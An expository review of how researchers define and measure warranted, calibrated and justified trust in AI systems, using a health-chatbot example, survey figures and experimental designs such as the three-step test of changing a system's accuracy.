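# Measuring whether users' trust in AI systems is justified

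## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A person trusts an AI system when they believe that it will do what they expect of it and accept that it might not. Engineers and psychologists began to study this attitude in the 1980s, in people who worked with automatic equipment and computerized decision aids, and have since studied it in people who use chatbots. People often depend on systems whose errors they cannot see. Researchers can fairly easily ask them how much they trust such a system, but finding out whether that trust is justified is harder and requires other evidence.

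A man comes home from a long flight with a sore, swollen calf and asks a chatbot whether he needs a doctor. It tells him he has probably strained a muscle, so he spends the next two days on the sofa. Trust is his belief that the answer is sound. Reliance is the behavior of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. Staying on the sofa is reliance, and would be even if he doubted the answer. Trustworthiness is the chatbot's capacity to do what he trusts it to do. Here that means telling a strained muscle from a blood clot, which can feel much the same and needs prompt treatment.

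Questions like his are now common. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34 percent use chatbots for health, 25 percent to work out what is causing symptoms and 15 percent to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In a poll published in March, KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 58 percent of those who had asked an AI tool about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among all adults under 30, though, about one in five had asked and not followed up.

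### Each can occur without the others

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness often occur together, but one does not prove another. For example, people can rely on a system they trust very little. Suppose a man who thinks poorly of chatbots has to decide at two in the morning whether to go to the emergency room. He follows a chatbot's answer because he has no time to find a better one. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes the same thing between colleagues. An employee may cooperate with someone they distrust because a manager would punish any betrayal, or because there is nobody else to work with.

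People's reasons for asking chatbots about their health suggest that using AI without much trust in it is not rare. Among the users KFF polled in March, 65 percent named speed as a major reason, 19 percent the cost of seeing a provider, and 18 percent the lack of a regular provider or an appointment (38 percent among users under 30). Only 18 percent said a major reason was that they thought the information was as reliable as a provider's. Another 47 percent called that a minor reason, so trust plays some part. These are reasons for asking, and people may not act on the reply. Still, the number of people who use health chatbots is not a good measure of trust, because it includes many who asked a chatbot because they could not get an appointment.

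People can also trust a system without relying on it. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) gives the example of a driver who says that the car's navigation system picks the best route at rush hour, but takes the usual road anyway. An operator in an industrial plant may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

Some of the best-known cases of misplaced trust in automation come from transport. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that shaped much of the later research, describes the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also cites the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control as it flew the aircraft into a crash.

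The review's example of distrust in a good system comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The review also describes a laboratory study in which Liu, Fuld and Wickens built automation that copied each participant's own behavior and therefore performed exactly as well as the participant did. People still had more confidence in themselves than in the machine.

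### Misuse and disuse

Early researchers worried about accidents. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the subject to the computer decision aids of the early 1980s, whose users tended to accept advice even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant. Automation bias is the tendency to favor an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information from other sources, even when that information is correct. Researchers also found the opposite problem, with some operators disregarding sound information from control systems. By 1987 Bonnie Muir had proposed a model of how trust between people and machines develops, to help match users' trust to what a decision aid could do.

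Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave over-reliance on automation and its neglect or underuse their standard names, misuse and disuse. Misuse leads people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, many of which they traced to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. For example, suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches 99 percent of faults but also sounds in 1 percent of the hours without one. Over a thousand hours, it will sound about once for a real fault and ten times when there is none. An operator therefore has a reason to learn to ignore the alarm, but will then miss the real fault too.

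Parasuraman and Riley added a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without considering how this affects the people who do the remaining work. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so misplaced reliance does not always start with the user.

Later research on decision aids describes algorithm aversion, a tendency related to disuse, in which people reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a human. Experiments have found both algorithm aversion and automation bias, and neither is a fixed trait of people in general.

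One bad outcome does not establish misuse. Lee and See note that it may be right to rely on an imperfect system even though this will sometimes lead to a wrong result. They also report Neville Moray's argument that operators who check a reliable machine only occasionally may be following the best policy available, because checking takes effort and failures are rare. The man with the sore calf might have been sensible to believe the chatbot even if he did have a clot. Judging his decision would require knowing how often such answers are wrong and how much harm a mistake could do.

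Lee and See added an account of how trust leads to reliance, and why it often does not. They borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust is one of the attitudes that shape intentions. Self-confidence is among the strongest of the others, and operators tend to prefer manual control when they trust themselves more than the machine. Even after an operator forms an intention, time pressure or a wrong setting can prevent them from acting on it. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not determine it, so researchers cannot safely infer one from the other.

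Reliance also affects trust. People learn what a system can do largely by using it, so someone who distrusts a good system and avoids it has little chance to discover that it is good. With some kinds of automation, such as a pump controller, users can observe how the system performs only by handing over the task. Lee and See think this may be one reason trust doesn't fully recover after a faulty machine improves.

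They then judged whether trust is appropriate by comparing it with the system's capability. Calibration is the match between the two. Users overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capability, and distrust it when their trust falls short. Two further terms describe how precisely trust follows capability. Resolution is poor when a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust, as when a user trusts an excellent chatbot and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is high when trust is tied to particular functions or moments. For example, a user might believe a chatbot's explanation of a lab report but doubt its guess about a swollen leg.

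Lee and See therefore advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." This advice was useful because designers can easily increase trust in ways that have nothing to do with capability. They cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as response speed, a physical address and photographs of the organization. Lee and See also suggest that a simpler, less capable machine might serve people better than a superior one they cannot understand, if the result depends on their knowing when to rely on it.

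### Two definitions of trust

For Lee and See, trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. The agent may be a person or a machine. Mayer and colleagues, writing nine years earlier about people in organizations, define it as one party's readiness to make itself vulnerable to what another party does. The trusting party is willing because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other.

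In both definitions, someone expects something of another party and stands to lose if the expectation fails. Lee and See define trust as the favorable attitude itself, whereas Mayer and colleagues define it as the readiness to take a risk because of that attitude. The driver who praises the navigation system but ignores its route trusts it in Lee and See's sense but not, at least on that trip, in Mayer and colleagues' sense.

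Wisniewski and colleagues try to reconcile the two. In their model, a person judges how trustworthy the system is and weighs that against the perceived risk of doing without it, which determines whether they are willing to use it. This explains how someone can judge a system correctly and still make a bad decision about using it. The man with the sore calf may correctly rate the chatbot as middling but follow it anyway because he believes that no doctor could see him for a week. His mistake is about the alternative rather than the chatbot.

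This difference makes trust harder to measure. Asking people how far they trust a system measures an attitude, while watching whether they comply measures behavior, from which researchers can infer willingness only after ruling out other causes such as workload and lack of time. Researchers may report either result as "trust". Most researchers do not share a definition of trust either. The supplement to *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, which reviews the methods of earlier studies, lists eleven definitions. Nine of the surveyed studies (about 11 percent) used Lee and See's definition, and five (about 6 percent) used that of Mayer and colleagues.

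When evaluating AI systems, it is better to use "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for what people do. This also avoids a difficulty in the older definition, which Mayer and colleagues meant for a party that one perceives to act "with volition". It is doubtful that users see a chatbot that way, and their perceptions surely vary.

Risk is still a useful part of the definition of trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) say that a user trusts a system only if they believe it could produce an outcome they don't want. A person who thinks that a chatbot cannot be wrong does not trust it in this sense, because they are not knowingly accepting any risk. Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish distrust from the absence of trust. A person who distrusts a system believes that it may act against their interest and refuses the risk for that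 reason, while someone who has never thought about the system has no such belief. Either person can get a low score on a trust scale.

### What a trust score leaves out

Trust ratings alone don't show whether users' trust is justified. Suppose two clinics each offer patients a symptom chatbot, and patients at both give it an average trust rating of 6 out of 7. If the chatbot gives the right advice 95% of the time at one clinic and 60% at the other, patients' trust is much better justified at the first. A rise in the ratings would be just as hard to interpret. Patients might have come to appreciate a good chatbot they used to dismiss, or someone might have given a poor one a more reassuring manner.

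High trust is not a reliable sign of careless use. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low detected 18.7 percent. This is the opposite of what the word "complacency" suggests, but it is a single result, and the scale measures a general tendency to trust automation, not trust in one particular machine.

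National polls have the same problem. In March, KFF found that 69 percent of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18 percent of those who had not. People who trust these tools may be more likely to try them, or trying them may build trust, and a single poll cannot establish which. Neither explanation would show that the advice was good. Users may not have known either, since half of the AI users in an earlier KFF poll said they were not confident they could tell whether information from chatbots was true.

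An evaluation that reports only a high level of trust does not show whether that trust is justified. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly conclude from recent experiments on AI advice that measurements of trust do not reveal whether people rely on the advice when they should. Researchers have tried to address this problem with better questionnaires and by counting how often users follow right and wrong advice.

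Reporting the chatbot's accuracy alongside the man's rating of it helps, but it isn't enough to show whether his trust is justified. Suppose the chatbot is excellent at telling strains from clots. His trust is warranted only if the chatbot's trustworthiness caused it. He may instead have believed the answer because it was fluent and came immediately, in which case he would have believed a bad chatbot just as readily. His rating would be the same either way, so further evidence is needed.

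## When trust counts as warranted

Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They take this to mean that, in theory, changing the system's capacity to do what the person trusts it to do would also change the person's trust. If the trust would stay the same, it is unwarranted. The man with the sore calf therefore had warranted trust in the chatbot only if he would have trusted it less had it been bad at telling strains from clots.

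Jacovi and colleagues apply the same rule to distrust. If a patient stops asking a chatbot about leg pain because it keeps missing clots, the patient's distrust is warranted, and they count that as a good result. Few systems are good at everything, and people can still get some use out of a flawed one if they distrust it on the tasks it does badly.

The main example Jacovi and colleagues give is a user who trusts a model to make correct predictions and works with it through a well-designed interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because a company with a large budget can pay for both, but the interface does not make the model accurate. Ruining the model's predictions while leaving the interface unchanged would reduce the user's trust if it came from the model's performance, but not if it came from the interface. They cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an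 interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

Sociologists who study trust between people count it as justified if the trusted person did not betray it. Jacovi and colleagues think this definition suits people because blame is hard to assign among them. For example, a friend who was able and willing to help may catch a cold and not turn up. They argue that an AI system has no real intent and its capabilities are well defined, so researchers can ask directly what caused the trust. Their rule, which judges trust by its cause, is stricter than the sociologists'. Someone who trusts an excellent model because of its interface has unwarranted trust, even though the model will perform well. The strictness is useful because the interface may look just as good after the model gets worse or the company switches to a different one.

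### Reasoning and track records

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when it comes from the way the system reasons. The user has to understand the system's true reasoning, and that reasoning has to match the user's existing idea of good reasoning. They compare this to a patient's trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient does not need to understand the studies, only to see that they are respectable and agree with what the doctor claims. If the man with the sore calf knew that a long flight can cause clots and could see that the chatbot took his flight into account, he would have some basis for intrinsic trust.

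A system's simplicity is not enough to make trust in it warranted. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions, but can't tell whether the questions are the right ones without some idea of what an expert would ask.

It is also hard to know whether an explanation shows the true reasoning. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) repeat the two conditions but warn that explanations leave things out and can mislead users, for example by making a model look fairer than it is. Trust based on an explanation unrelated to how the system reached its answer is no more warranted than trust based on an impressive interface. Expertise does not reliably protect users either. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists who understood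 some of the mathematics developed unwarranted trust in models.

Extrinsic trust comes from what the system does, much as a patient might trust a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses or who graduated from a school with demanding examinations. Jacovi and colleagues describe this as essentially trust in the evaluation. It requires both a trustworthy model and a trustworthy test, ideally one that only a capable system could pass.

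They list three kinds of evaluation. An expert can examine the system and give an opinion that others rely on. Developers can observe how the system performs in actual use, where the cases are realistic but uncontrolled and the right answers may be unknown. Developers can also use a test set, a collection of examples with known answers. Test sets rarely resemble real use closely, but researchers can design them to check something specific, such as whether a model works equally well for people of different races.

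A high score can be a poor reason for trust. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about leg pain, all written by doctors who list every relevant symptom. Patients may write only that their leg feels funny. The score would be accurate, but a patient who expected the chatbot to be right 95 percent of the time would be relying on a test of a different task. Jacovi and colleagues note that a score also loses its value if conditions change after the test, or if it measures something other than what the user expects of the system.

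### The three-step test

Based on this definition, researchers can test for warranted trust by measuring a user's trust, changing the system's real trustworthiness, and measuring the user's trust again. They can handicap the system, improve its predictions, or replace it with an oracle that is always right. For Jacovi and colleagues, the amount the user's trust changes indicates the level of warranted trust.

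Suppose a patient thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a chatbot's next answer will be right. Researchers then make the chatbot worse, so that its accuracy falls from 90 percent to 60 percent, and let the patient keep using it. If the patient's estimate falls to 55 percent, much of the original trust depended on the chatbot's accuracy. If it falls only to 78 percent, most of the trust must have come from something else.

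The size of the change in trust is more informative than whether trust changed at all. Almost anyone would lose trust in a chatbot that began to answer in gibberish, so if any change in capacity counts, nearly all trust is warranted to some degree. A larger handicap also tends to produce a larger drop in trust, so it is better to divide the change in trust by the change in accuracy. In the example, this gives 25/30, or about 0.83, for the first patient and 2/30, or about 0.07, for the second. The direction of the change matters too, although the definition does not mention it. A user whose trust rises as the system gets worse, perhaps because the worse version sounds more certain, has not shown warranted trust in any useful sense.

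Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that any study of whether explanations improve trust must also establish how trustworthy the model is. This is because a good explanation should lower trust in a model that is worse than people thought. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a scoping review from 2025, found that researchers often confuse measuring trust with measuring the properties of a system that would warrant it.

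### Calibration and evidence

Two other standards compete with this one. Calibration requires users' trust to match the system's reliability, whatever caused that trust. Löfström (2023), in *On the Definition of Appropriate Trust*, describes how Merritt and colleagues measured calibration by asking users how reliable an aid was and comparing their answers with its actual reliability.

Many researchers treat calibration and warrant as the same thing. Jacovi and colleagues encourage this by remarking that people sometimes describe warranted trust as trust calibrated with trustworthiness, and Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this description as their definition. Miller writes that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, but then gives a table that counts any trust in a trustworthy system as warranted.

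The other standard is whether the user's evidence supports the trust. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, call trust justified if it is "well-founded in light of the evidence presented". They think what ultimately matters is whether the system deserves trust, but users can judge that only from their evidence. Their definition requires the evidence to give the user a good reason to trust the system, but a user who still declines need not be making a mistake. Other researchers use the term differently. Mehrotra and colleagues, for instance, apply "justified trust" to behavior that suits the system's trustworthiness, whatever the user believes.

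The same person's trust can count as warranted under one standard but not under another. Suppose two users, Ruth and Omar, each estimate how likely their chatbot is to answer the next question correctly. Researchers then reduce both chatbots' accuracy by 30 percentage points.

| | Accuracy | Trust | Change in trust per point of accuracy | Trust minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70%, then 40% | 95%, then 65% | 30/30 = 1 | 25 points, then 25 |
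| Omar | 80%, then 50% | 80%, then 80% | 0/30 = 0 | 0 points, then 30 |

Ruth does as well as anyone could on the three-step test, although she always trusts the chatbot too much. Omar fails it completely, but anyone who had checked his calibration before the change would have found it perfect. Ferrario and Loi (2022) make the general point in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that a causal link to trustworthiness "does not justify a specific level of trust". Mehrotra and colleagues describe the opposite of Ruth's error, in which a user trusts a nearly perfect system very little and a perfect one only slightly more. That user's trust also moves in the right direction but is still much too low.

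Ruth's responsiveness is useful. Her estimate is always 25 points too high, so anyone who knew this could subtract 25 to find the chatbot's accuracy, which they couldn't do with Omar's estimate. But Ruth may still make bad decisions based on hers. If she sees a doctor only when her trust falls below 60 percent, she could stay at home relying on a chatbot that is wrong more often than it is right.

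Whether their trust is justified depends on what they have seen. If Omar read a careful test that found the chatbot 80 percent accurate, his trust was justified, at least until he had reason to think the chatbot had changed. His trust was never justified if he gives every machine 80 percent. Ruth's 95 percent is unjustified if she compared 100 answers with her doctor's and found 70 of them right. But she might get her figures from a hospital that tests the chatbot every month and, because of an unnoticed grading error, overstates its accuracy by 25 points. Her trust would then have good evidence behind it and would rise and fall with the chatbot's accuracy, but it would still be far too high.

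Philosophers would disagree about whether to call Ruth's trust justified in that last case. Internalists judge a belief by the reasons the person has, and hers are good. Externalists judge it by whether the process that produced it is reliable, and the hospital's grading is not. Ferrario and Loi say their account is compatible with either view.

Ferrario and Loi conclude that trust should ideally be both justified and warranted, because it can be one without the other. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a justified belief that is true by luck, and a user's belief that a system is trustworthy can also be justified but true by luck. As an example of warranted trust that isn't justified, they imagine a physician who stops checking an AI system's output because a new feature displays summary statistics about its training data. It is doubtful that this trust is warranted,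 since the feature might have impressed the physician just as much on a bad system. Ruth is a clearer example if she found that 70 out of 100 answers were right and still expects 95.

### Hard cases

Jacovi and colleagues consider trust in a reliable system unwarranted if people trust it for its polish. Ferrario and Loi give a similar example of a physician who hardly checks a system's output because the interface is easy to use or because colleagues spoke well of it. Mehrotra and colleagues are more lenient. They think such trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as when a shopper with little evidence about an online store's products trusts the store to some degree because its website looks good, and that trust matches how trustworthy the store is.

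A chatbot's polish can be evidence of its accuracy. Suppose 80 percent of polished chatbots are accurate, compared with 40 percent of plain ones, because careful companies work hard on both polish and accuracy. A user who knows this has a good reason to trust an unfamiliar chatbot more if it is polished. The trust would still be unwarranted, because the polish would remain if this chatbot became less accurate, giving the user no warning. Polish will also stop being a good reason for trust once careless companies can afford it.

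When users trust an AI system because a regulator has certified it, they are relying on the regulator's test. Scharowski studied labels that tell users that qualified auditors have found a system trustworthy, and stressed that such cues have to be truthful. How much trust a certificate justifies depends on how well the test separates good systems from bad ones. Suppose 100 of 200 health chatbots meet a safety standard. A test that passes 95 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones will certify 95 good chatbots and 20 bad ones. A certified chatbot then has about an 83 percent chance (95 in 115) of meeting the standard. If the regulator certified every chatbot, the chance would be 50 percent, but patients who knew nothing about the test might trust the certificate just as much.

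If the regulator's test is good, trust based on the certificate is warranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition. A chatbot that had been bad from the beginning would probably have failed, and patients who saw no certificate would have trusted it less. The three-step test could easily miss this. If researchers handicap the chatbot after it has been certified, the certificate will still be on the screen and patients' trust may not change at all. The researchers would then conclude that none of it was warranted. To get the right answer, they would have to send the handicapped chatbot back to the regulator and show patients the result. The same is true of Omar, if his 80 percent came from a careful test. He would have believed a lower figure if the chatbot had been worse when the testers examined it, but he can't tell if it has got worse since.

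Even repeated certification would detect only some changes in accuracy. If the pass mark is 90 percent, a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 98 to 92 percent keeps its certificate, while one that falls from 91 to 89 percent loses it. Trust based on the certificate would therefore drop sharply after the smaller fall but not after the larger one.

Some philosophers distinguish trust from confidence. In the tradition Manzini and colleagues describe, a person who relies on a hospital because of licensing rules and professional norms, without knowing the staff's motives, has confidence in it rather than trust. The more assurance such rules provide, the less the person needs to trust anyone.

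Jacovi and colleagues do not extend their definition to cases where people trust a model because they trust the company that made it. They regard this as indirect trust between people, and the question of whether it is warranted as "ill-defined". Their example is that people who face discrimination may be more willing to trust an AI tool made by a team that represents them.

This is a large gap, since a user who has never tried a chatbot may know little about it except who made it. The gap is also hard to reconcile with their acceptance of expert opinion as a source of extrinsic trust, because they admit that whether an expert deserves trust is itself a question about trust between people. The difference may be that the expert has examined the system, while a brand's reputation may come from other products. A company famous for its phones will not lose its reputation as soon as its chatbot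 gets worse. If the reputation comes from the chatbot's own record, trust in the brand begins to resemble extrinsic trust.

Manzini and colleagues include the developer from the start, asking whether the company is competent and whether its interests match the user's. For example, a user might think of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit them, when the company has designed it to favor airlines and hotels that pay. The user could be right to trust the company's competence but wrong to trust its motives. Manzini and colleagues want users to have evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight so that they can judge both. A test that varied only the assistant's accuracy would not detect misplaced trust in the company's motives.

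Finally, some users never find out whether the answers were right. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash that clears up by itself learns almost nothing about its accuracy. If the chatbot gets worse but writes as well as before, the patient's trust will probably stay the same and so fail the three-step test, though it might still match the chatbot's accuracy by chance. The evidence standard is harder to apply here because the patient's own experience supports neither high nor low trust, while a published test might support either.

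A result of zero, meaning that the patient's trust did not fall when the AI's accuracy did, is ambiguous. The patient may ignore mistakes, or may have had no chance to notice them. Researchers can separate these possibilities by repeating the experiment and revealing the correct answers the second time. If trust then falls along with accuracy, the patient had lacked the information needed to notice the mistakes.

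### What the test can separate

The three-step test can distinguish trust that depends on how well a system works from trust that does not, but only if nothing except the system's capacity changes. A handicapped chatbot may also write clumsily or reply more slowly. If users trust it less because it writes clumsily, their trust has changed because the system's capacity did, so on a literal reading it is warranted. Yet they would still be misled by a chatbot that made the same mistakes in good prose. The worry is realistic because Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that conversational agents tend to produce believable content even when it is untrue. Researchers should therefore keep the wording, length and speed of the answers as similar as they can while they change the accuracy. They can then change the presentation while keeping the accuracy fixed, to find out how much trust comes from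 presentation alone.

The starting point and direction of the change can also affect the result. A user who gives a chatbot the highest possible rating can't raise that rating when the chatbot improves, but might lower it sharply when the chatbot gets worse. The order of changes may matter too. If a user who has seen a chatbot make many mistakes is slow to trust it again, the response measured when the system is made worse will differ from the response measured when it is then repaired.

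Researchers also have to choose what to count as trust. Ferrario and Loi suggest looking at how much people monitor a system, because they think someone who trusts it checks it less. This works only if people are free to check. In their example, a physician has read about a system's good test results and believes them, but would still like to supervise it. The physician doesn't check the system because they aren't allowed to, not because they trust it.

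Ruth's case shows that the test does not establish whether the level of trust is right, but the same experiment can provide most of what is needed to find out. If researchers measure trust at several levels of accuracy, they can see how steeply trust rises and how far it is from the accuracy at each level. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave people systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable.

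Comparing the levels requires a common scale, however. A percentage estimate can be compared with a percentage accuracy, but nobody knows what accuracy a rating of 5 out of 7 should match. The three-step test avoids this problem because it only requires the rating to change. The choice of accuracy measure also affected some results in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which compared people's trust with several measures of a system's performance. These included precision, the share of the system's alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that it catches.

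The hardest limitation is that the definition applies to one person, while experiments usually measure groups. To know whether the man's trust was warranted, we would need to know what he would have believed after the same conversation with a worse chatbot. We can't test this on him, because he has already had the conversation once.

Miller describes two ways around this. In the first, each participant gets to know two systems, one of which the researchers know is better, for instance because they added random errors to the other. Participants then choose which system to rely on for a series of tasks, without seeing the systems' answers first. In the second, each participant meets only one system and chooses between relying on it and doing the task alone. The researchers then compare participants who met the good system with those who met the bad one. Both designs measure reliance, so researchers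 need to ask about trust separately, and results from the second also depend on how much participants trust themselves.

Testing the same person twice comes closer to the definition, but people also change for other reasons, such as getting bored or learning to ask better questions. A comparison group whose chatbot stays the same can show how large these effects are on average. Changing the chatbot several times in a different order would give a better estimate for each person, though participants may notice and start watching for mistakes more closely than they would at home.

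Comparing separate groups avoids those problems but gives only an average. Suppose trust averages 80 percent among people who used an accurate chatbot and 65 percent among people who used an inaccurate one. Everyone's trust might have been 15 points lower with the inaccurate chatbot, or half the people might have trusted it 30 points less and the other half exactly as much. In the second case, half the users' trust does not respond to the chatbot's accuracy, but the average does not show this. Similarly, an average difference of zero could result from some people's trust falling and others' rising. Such averages can help a hospital choose between two chatbot designs, but they do not establish whether any particular patient's trust is warranted.

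## What is at stake and what the system is trusted to do

The three-step test assumes that the user trusted the system to begin with. Jacovi and colleagues place two conditions on any study that measures trust. The user must depend on the system and stand to lose something if it fails, and the researchers must specify the "contract", meaning what the user is trusting the system to do. A contract can be stated or only implied, and a health chatbot may have several, such as giving correct answers and keeping patients' questions private.

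### Something to lose

Trust requires risk, which Jacovi and colleagues illustrate with a system that scores credit applicants. A wrong score poses different risks to different people. A loan officer who follows it may lend to someone who defaults, while an applicant may be refused a loan they deserve or charged too much interest. A volunteer who looks at the scores in an experiment may face no risk.

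The user also has to need the system's help. If someone already knows the answer to a question, the AI's answer cannot harm them. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. There is no trust to measure when nobody is taking a risk, and people's opinions of a model do not establish what it can do. Researchers can measure trustworthiness without putting anyone at risk.

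Jacovi and colleagues sorted the data sets in ERASER, a collection for testing how well language systems can give reasons for their answers, to illustrate how few research tasks meet the condition. They measured effort by average text length, expecting people to depend more on AI when there is a lot to read. They set the threshold at about 774 tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes a few minutes to read. They also asked whether a wrong answer would have any bad consequence in ordinary use.

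Three of the seven data sets failed on consequences because their designers meant them only to test particular language skills. In one of these, e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the average example is 16 tokens long. The examples in FEVER, a fact-checking data set, were too short at 327 tokens. Only two or three data sets qualified. One was Evidence Inference, in which the user reads an article about a medical trial and decides whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it, or did neither. These articles average 4,761 tokens.

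This sorting is rough. The movie reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, which puts them at the threshold for effort, but mistaking a bad review for a good one seems to harm no one. Length is also a poor measure of how much someone depends on a system. The man with the sore calf could describe his problem in two sentences, but rereading them would not have told him whether he had a clot. Jacovi and colleagues accept that even an easy task may require trust if the stakes are high, and that the stakes depend on how people use a system. A fact-checking tool matters more to an editor about to print a story than to a volunteer labeling examples.

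### Whether a cash bonus is enough

Researchers cannot let participants miss a patient's blood clot for an experiment, but they can give participants something to lose by paying a small bonus for each correct answer. Bonuses are especially tempting because most participants in reliance studies are laypeople, who would not be held responsible for a bad loan or a missed diagnosis.

On a literal reading, even a ten-cent bonus meets the requirement for risk if the participant wants the money and thinks the AI might be wrong. But Jacovi and colleagues also recommend studying trust only where both the effort and the vulnerability are considerable, and they don't say how much money that would take.

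A small bonus can hide large differences in trust. Suppose a correct answer earns 20 cents, and a participant can either accept the AI's answer or spend three minutes finding the right one. At $12 an hour, those three minutes are worth 60 cents. Checking adds 2 cents to the expected bonus for a participant who thinks the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and 10 cents for one who thinks it is right only 50 percent of the time. Both would do best to accept every answer, so they would behave the same way although one trusts the AI far more than the other. The bonus would have to exceed $6 before checking was worthwhile for the more trusting participant. Either of them might check if the question were about their own health.

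Researchers can test how much the stakes matter by varying the bonus between participants. They can also ask participants whether they would mind losing the money and whether they think the AI could be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues want researchers to confirm both points before measuring trust.

Researchers could also study people who have a real decision to make. The three-step test is harder to run with them, because it would be wrong to make a chatbot worse while patients are depending on it. Researchers could instead improve the chatbot and see whether patients' trust rises, but this would not show whether patients notice when a chatbot gets worse.

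### Naming the contract

A question such as "Do you trust this system?" does not specify what the system is supposed to do. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that sorts cases into two categories and is right half the time. It might still merit trust in some cases, even though it does no better overall than random guessing, because its mistakes may follow a pattern. For example, a credit-scoring model may be more likely to be right about some groups of people than others.

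Suppose the model judges 100 salaried applicants and 100 self-employed ones. It judges 90 of the salaried applicants correctly but only 10 of the self-employed, so it is right half the time overall. A loan officer who knows this can trust its judgments of salaried applicants and ignore the rest. The officer could also reverse its judgments of the self-employed and be right 90 percent of the time overall. A coin toss would be right about half the time in each group, so the officer would have no pattern to learn.

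Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than trusting its general performance. This is too strong as a general rule, because a patient can sensibly trust the next answer from a chatbot that is right 99 percent of the time, even if its few mistakes are unpredictable. It is simpler to say that being right in general and being right about a particular group are different contracts. The credit model breaks a contract to be right about most applicants but keeps a contract to be right about most salaried ones. It also breaks any contract to treat salaried and self-employed applicants equally, so a self-employed applicant has good reason to distrust it even if the loan officer finds it useful.

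To test whether users have learned such a pattern, researchers can show them new cases and ask them to predict the model's answers. This is called simulatability. Jacovi and colleagues consider it useful but warn that it does not establish trust. A loan officer might predict the model's mistakes perfectly and refuse to use the model because of them. The test also cannot reveal a broken contract that leaves no trace in individual answers, such as a breach of a promise to keep data private.

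Contracts also depend on circumstances. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents but expects it to crash on long ones or those with several high-resolution images. After each upgrade, he becomes wary of many of its functions again. Because his trust varies with the task and the software version, a single rating could not describe it.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest using the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, which include privacy, security, fairness and human oversight, as a list of possible contracts. Each contract needs its own evidence, and in the three-step test researchers have to change the capacity that the contract is about. If they make a chatbot less accurate and patients still trust it to protect their privacy as much as before, this does not show that that trust is unwarranted. Sometimes the contract needs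 to be more precise. For example, fairness has several mathematical definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them, so researchers have to choose one.

A developer and a user may also have different contracts in mind. A patient might assume that a chatbot will keep a conversation confidential because a doctor would, although the company never promised this. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want developers to state which contracts their systems keep.

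### Competence and alignment

Some contracts concern an assistant's skill, and others concern whose interests it serves. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) distinguish competence trust from alignment trust. Competence trust is the belief that an assistant has the skills to do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is the belief that the assistant or its developers have the right motives and commitments toward the user, so that the assistant suits the user's preferences, interests and values. Most of these researchers work at Google, which develops such assistants.

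In a related paper, Manzini and colleagues apply both ideas to the assistant and to its developer. This gives four separate beliefs, and a user can be right about one and wrong about another.

| What the user believes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The assistant can do the task | Tests on cases like the user's own, scored by people who know the right answers |
| The assistant serves the user's interests | Tests in which the user's interests conflict with someone else's |
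| The developer is able to make a safe and capable assistant | Its record of finding and fixing faults, its work with experts in the field, and safety tests that outsiders can check |
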